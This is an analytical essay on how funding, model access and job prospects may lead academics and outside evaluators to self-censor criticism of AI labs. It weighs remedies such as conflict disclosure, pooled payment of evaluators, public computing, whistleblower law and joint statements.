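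Labs have sometimes treated critics well. In a post answering Buckmaster and Alpöge's suspicions, OpenAI also congratulated them on a "remarkable mathematical achievement" and recognised that they were first to solve their version of the Euler problem. OpenAI extended its safe harbour after reading a draft that criticised its rules, and it kept working with METR after METR complained about testing time. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, responded to the medallists with an argument, writing that their objections "will not age well". These cases count against the idea that labs routinely retaliate. But there seems to be no clear public case of a lab giving new money to an outside academic who had already accused it of misconduct, and such a case would reassure grantees more than any of these.

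### How missing criticism would weaken scrutiny

Suppose the doctoral student from the earlier example publishes the technical analysis of a lab's safety test but leaves out the conclusion that the lab misled the public. A legislative committee then holds a hearing on safety testing. Its staff look for witnesses by reading published work and asking around, and they find the student's paper, which is a competent discussion of testing methods. No witness knows of the accusation, so no legislator asks the company about it.

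Hearings usually have only a few witnesses, so one cautious expert can make a large difference. An academic with a lab grant can give an hour of true and useful testimony about the dangers of AI without mentioning what any company has done. How often this happens is unknown. No study appears to have compared the testimony of witnesses with and without ties to labs, although the public transcripts would make this possible.

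Fear should affect peer review less than any other form of criticism, because reviewers are normally anonymous. A reviewer who hopes to work at Anthropic can still write that an Anthropic paper overstates its results. But much AI safety research skips peer review. Transformer's essay on the field's insularity explains that even fast conferences take about three months, and many researchers think they don't have that long. They post papers online instead and discuss them on forums, where critics of a lab's paper must either use their real names or write under pseudonyms, which carry less weight.

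Peer review has problems, including overworked reviewers who hand papers to ChatGPT, and reviewers see only what authors submit. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers there for unflattering implications. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to start, an example of agenda shift. Outsiders who rely on the company's papers therefore see a filtered set.

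The former employee asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. This is one of the few first-hand statements of fear on the subject. He still voiced his criticism, but readers can't check who he is or what he saw, and OpenAI can more easily ignore him.

Self-censorship could also weaken expert comment in the press. If specialists who depend on a lab say they are too busy to discuss its new safety report, a reporter on deadline may quote whoever is willing to talk. The article would still contain criticism, so readers would notice nothing missing, but the critic might know less about safety tests and be easier for the lab to rebut. This is plausible but undocumented. Reporters had no trouble finding critics during the September disputes, but those were about credit for discoveries, which many mathematicians could discuss without inside knowledge.

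### Insularity and the comparison with climate science

Transformer's essay argues that AI safety has become a closed world in which the same people fund, conduct and judge the research. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI. AI safety researchers often have friends or partners at frontier labs. The essay reports that people generally handled these ties in good faith, but argues that the ties created at least the appearance of conflicts of interest.

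The evidence consists of interviews, funding figures and examples, and is stronger for selection and shared opinion than for fear. One example concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a lab has influenced what outsiders study without silencing anyone.

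One Transformer reader replied to the essay that most scholars at MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, do publish at a main conference, and another thought the criticism was a few years out of date. Someone who runs a safety programme agreed with the essay that the field doesn't check its reasoning carefully enough. None of them offered figures. The essay discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so it is a small example of a publication criticising the circle that funds it.

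The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, says that if fossil-fuel companies paid most of the world's climate scientists, the public wouldn't get an accurate picture of the climate crisis.

The comparison is partly right that companies pay most of the researchers. Most new AI PhDs go into industry, but companies funded only a small share of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas counted, so the description fits the profession as a whole better than it fits academic research. Evidence from medicine and the patent office supports the comparison's other claim, that the money distorts what the public hears, but nobody has measured this for AI labs.

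Outsiders need a lab's permission to test its unreleased models, whereas Hao's hypothetical climate scientists could still measure air temperature without asking an oil company.

But the comparison is misleading about what bias would look like. An oil company would presumably want its scientists to play down global warming. Leaders of AI labs often say that their technology could be catastrophic, and Transformer argues that they use such warnings to present themselves as the responsible people to build it. A researcher can therefore sound very alarmed about AI without displeasing a lab. Researchers' level of worry about AI could easily show no sign of industry influence, even if they avoided saying anything about the companies that paid them.

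## Arrangements meant to make criticism safer

In the earlier formula, a person speaks if the benefit of speaking (B) exceeds the chance of a penalty (p) times the loss it would bring (L). A remedy can make criticism safer by lowering p or L, or more worthwhile by raising B. Disclosure, the most common remedy, barely changes B, p or L.

### Disclosing ties to labs

A researcher who discloses a tie tells readers who paid for the work, gave credits for it or arranged access to a model. The main purpose is to help readers decide how far to trust a paper. Disclosure changes p and L little, because a lab can stop supporting a critic whether or not readers know about the tie. It may raise B for someone who criticises their own funder, since readers tend to believe people who speak against their own interests.

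Two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, have different disclosure rules. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to list funding and competing interests from the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors submitting a paper to disclose conflicts, such as industry funding for work that evaluates the funder's own product. Reviewers don't normally see the ICML disclosures, so one could judge a favourable study of Claude without knowing that Anthropic paid for it. Readers get a short summary in the published paper.

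FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, makes a competing-interests statement optional in its latest guide for authors, but requires every author to say whether they used generative AI to write the paper (FAccT, 2026).

Under the NeurIPS rule, the doctoral student from the earlier example would have to list free credits from the lab. The rule doesn't mention early access to an unreleased model or a pending job application, although the application probably matters more to the student than the credits do. ICML's rule also covers "other substantive conflicts of interest", which could include both, but authors have to decide that themselves.

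Authors often don't follow disclosure rules. Most of the company ties behind the social media papers described earlier were not disclosed, even though the journals had disclosure policies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that disclosure had improved, and none of the papers mentioned the company ties of the academics who had edited them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta had publicly named more than a thousand people it had funded, but a search found only 472 independent publications that acknowledged Meta funding. The paper attributes this more to loose norms than to deliberate concealment. It proposes repeated prompts during submission, a database of conflicts shared by journals, and retraction when authors fail to disclose.

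Authors can also write a statement without thinking about it much. For *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) read every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. Authors use these statements to describe how their background might affect their work, but few reflected on how an industry affiliation might.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and sent the estimators suggested values. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators paired with this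 second group learned of the adviser's incentive from a note.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average size of the estimator's error | Estimator's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was hidden suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, they suggested values $7.10 above. Estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their errors grew. Their earnings also fell, but the drop was only marginally significant.

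Most people underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Cain describes it in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand about $255,000. This time the disclosure did lead estimators to discount the advice significantly.

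Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate more because they feel free to push harder once they have warned the other person, or because they expect that person to discount what they say.

Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, faced penalties or followed strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to spot. Cain was defending earlier work, but the point matters for self-censorship because a missing paragraph is even harder to detect than an inflated number. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect and also warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse.

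The students in these games earned money directly by misleading someone, while an academic with $1,000 in credits has a much weaker incentive. But a grantee who thanks Anthropic in the acknowledgements could feel that readers have had fair warning and write a gentler conclusion. Conferences should still require disclosure, if only because researchers need the records to count ties to labs and compare what funded and unfunded people write.

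### Separating payment from choice

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must file a yearly audit of their emissions. Under the system a court introduced in 1996, the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and many paid less than it cost to take the readings. An auditor who reported the truth could lose the client, much as an evaluator who writes a harsh report could lose access to a lab.

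Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that plants under the old system reported paying.
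- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

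Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors. This suggests that AI evaluators who hold back now might speak plainly if they had different incentives.

In the formula, random assignment and central payment lowered p, because a plant could no longer fire its auditor for a bad report. The checks and bonuses raised B by rewarding accuracy. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests the bonuses helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and if nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got.

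*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) similarly proposes that AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Companies would put a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. The paper estimates this share at $10 million to $50 million, based on companies that each spent $19 billion to $100 billion. At the same rate, the $650 billion in capital spending forecast for four technology companies in 2026 would yield $325 million, although not all of that spending is on general-purpose AI.

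Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the fund's first money. That would get the fund started quickly, but it could also give the labs influence over who counts as a qualified evaluator, which they could use to exclude the harshest ones.

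The bigger difficulty is access to the lab's models. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but a voluntary fund would have no such power over a lab. Even if the fund guaranteed an evaluator's fees, the lab could still refuse to let the evaluator test later models because of one harsh paragraph. Pooled payment removes that risk only if the lab must accept whichever evaluator the fund assigns.

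Labs can also make access less useful without refusing it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. The lowest lets an evaluator send the model requests and read its answers, and the highest also lets the evaluator examine its internal workings and retrain it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. If a regulator fixed the level and length of access in advance, labs would be less able to reward a lenient evaluator with more time.

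The random checks would be easier to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the first one's tests if the lab kept the same version of the model available. This would catch false results but not softened conclusions, because two evaluators can agree on a test score and still disagree about how alarming it is. A pollution reading requires less judgment because it is either above the legal limit or below it.

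### Public computing and rights to data

Public sources of computing and data reduce what a researcher loses if a lab withdraws its support. The main programme in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024.

In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026) announced that it would lead a new operations centre for NAIRR with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to NSF, the centre will run the national portal, coordinate suppliers and train users. The programme is therefore moving beyond its pilot stage, but its legal position is less secure, and MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

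NAIRR isn't fully independent of the labs either. Government Executive (2026) names OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its private partners, and NSF plans to continue such partnerships. A researcher who turns to NAIRR to avoid depending on OpenAI could end up using resources OpenAI supplies. NAIRR still offers some protection if public officials, rather than the company, choose who gets those resources.

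The federal task force that planned NAIRR estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, far more than the pilot has run on. The estimate is about ten times OpenAI's $250 million science initiative, but 0.4% of what four technology companies were due to spend in 2026 alone.

Public funding for research on technology's effects is small too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* counts $267 million in federal grants for misinformation research over the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because most of Meta's money went to building products, but they suggest that public funders can match little of what a large technology company spends.

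Public computing resources don't provide access to a closed model. Outsiders would need a legal right to that access. The nearest example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers approved by regulators request data from very large online platforms and search engines. The act covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as one of these services. Even then, the right to request data might not include an unreleased model or the records of its safety tests.

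A company can also provide data late or leave some of it out. Researchers in Social Science One, a voluntary data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. They had already produced several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but nobody outside the company could check the data against another source. Evaluators might have the same problem if a lab gave them incomplete records of a safety test. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls the EU law an essential first step whose effectiveness remains to be seen. It also recommends secure "clean rooms" for sensitive data, with independent boards to decide who may enter.

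### Legal protection for people outside the company

Whistleblower laws are meant to make retaliation less likely by forbidding it, and to reduce the harm by compensating people who suffer it. Most of these laws protect employees much more than outsiders.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, outside evaluators, academics with grants and job applicants, as well as many of a lab's own staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also protect independent contractors. Some paid evaluators might qualify as contractors, but an academic with a grant or free credits probably wouldn't.

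The EU Whistleblower Directive goes further. It covers self-employed people, volunteers, trainees, the staff of a company's contractors, and job applicants who learn of wrongdoing during recruitment. Since August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It bans retaliation such as blacklisting and the early cancellation of contracts, and a company that harms someone after they make a report must prove that it had another reason.

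An evaluator under contract to a lab in Europe could therefore be protected. The doctoral student probably wouldn't be, having found the fault by testing a public model, not by working for the lab or interviewing there. The directive also protects only reports about breaches of law, and a lab that misdescribes a voluntary safety test may not have broken any. Someone who publishes an accusation without first going to a regulator is usually unprotected, except in cases such as an emergency.

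Under American securities law, an outsider who gives the Securities and Exchange Commission original information about a violation can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. A report that a lab lied to investors about safety could qualify. But the scheme's ban on retaliation applies to employers, so it wouldn't help a student whose application the lab rejected.

Outsiders would also struggle to prove retaliation under any of these laws. A lab that rejects nearly every applicant can easily give another reason for rejecting a critic, and an evaluator has no general right to be invited to test the next model. Safe harbours help people who test models, but they don't cover lost jobs or grants.

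At an October 2024 workshop on outside evaluation, the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection among the barriers that AI auditors face, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said there that real examples of deterred research would help persuade legislators to act. People who have such examples may be afraid to share them, which would make protection harder to win.

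### Refusing lab money, waiting periods and joint statements

Researchers can also protect themselves by taking no money or credits from a lab. They then have none to lose, which lowers L, but they may still want a job there or need an account to test its models.

Refusing to work with companies can put academics at a disadvantage. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* criticises company influence at length but rejects a complete separation between universities and industry. Working with a company can give academics data they couldn't otherwise get and bring their ideas into products. An AI researcher who refuses all contact with a lab would also miss what its staff know about unreleased models, and might make mistakes that the lab could easily expose.

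Independence may also reduce a researcher's audience. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with company ties had about twice the impact of independent ones, measured by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. They couldn't tell whether this came from better data, company publicity or the researchers themselves. If refusing company support does reduce attention, it lowers B as well as L, so a researcher could be free to criticise a lab but reach fewer people.

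If the most sceptical researchers refuse to work with labs, those who remain will be friendlier to the labs, which could weaken scrutiny of unreleased models even if each refusal is sensible. A university could instead accept support on conditions. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests asking whether the company will see results before it decides to continue, whether it has processed the data first, and whether the researchers can share enough for others to criticise their work.

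Cooling-off periods are meant to weaken the incentive to please a possible future employer. If an evaluator's employees must wait a year before joining a lab they have assessed, the reward for pleasing that lab is smaller and more distant. Kempf's study of credit analysts, whose work got worse in their last year before joining a bank, gives this idea some support. But the study didn't test a waiting period, and analysts who planned ahead might respond to one by favouring a bank earlier.

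OpenAI's evaluation pilots include cooling-off terms, which make evaluators' staff wait before taking a job at a lab, but students and most academics have no equivalent rule. Longer waits would make it harder for evaluators to recruit people who could earn more at a lab. California courts generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so an evaluator in the state, where several labs have their headquarters, might be unable to enforce the wait.

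Joint statements lower p by spreading the risk. If a lab would quietly punish no more than three signatories of a letter, each of ten would face at most a 30% chance of a penalty, while each of a thousand would face at most 0.3%. B may rise too, because a group looks less extreme than a lone critic. However, a thousand people can rarely vouch for a specific accusation. The mathematicians' declaration attracted thousands of signatures, but it named no company. A joint statement gives little protection when only three people know that a lab misreported a test.

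Critics could publish anonymously, which lowers p much more but also reduces B, because they get no credit and readers can't judge their expertise or motives. A journalist or a university office could confirm who they are without naming them, which would make the accusation easier to believe. The lab may still be able to work out who they are. Apollo has six people on its OpenAI pilot, so if an anonymous account described something only those six had seen, OpenAI would have only six people to suspect.
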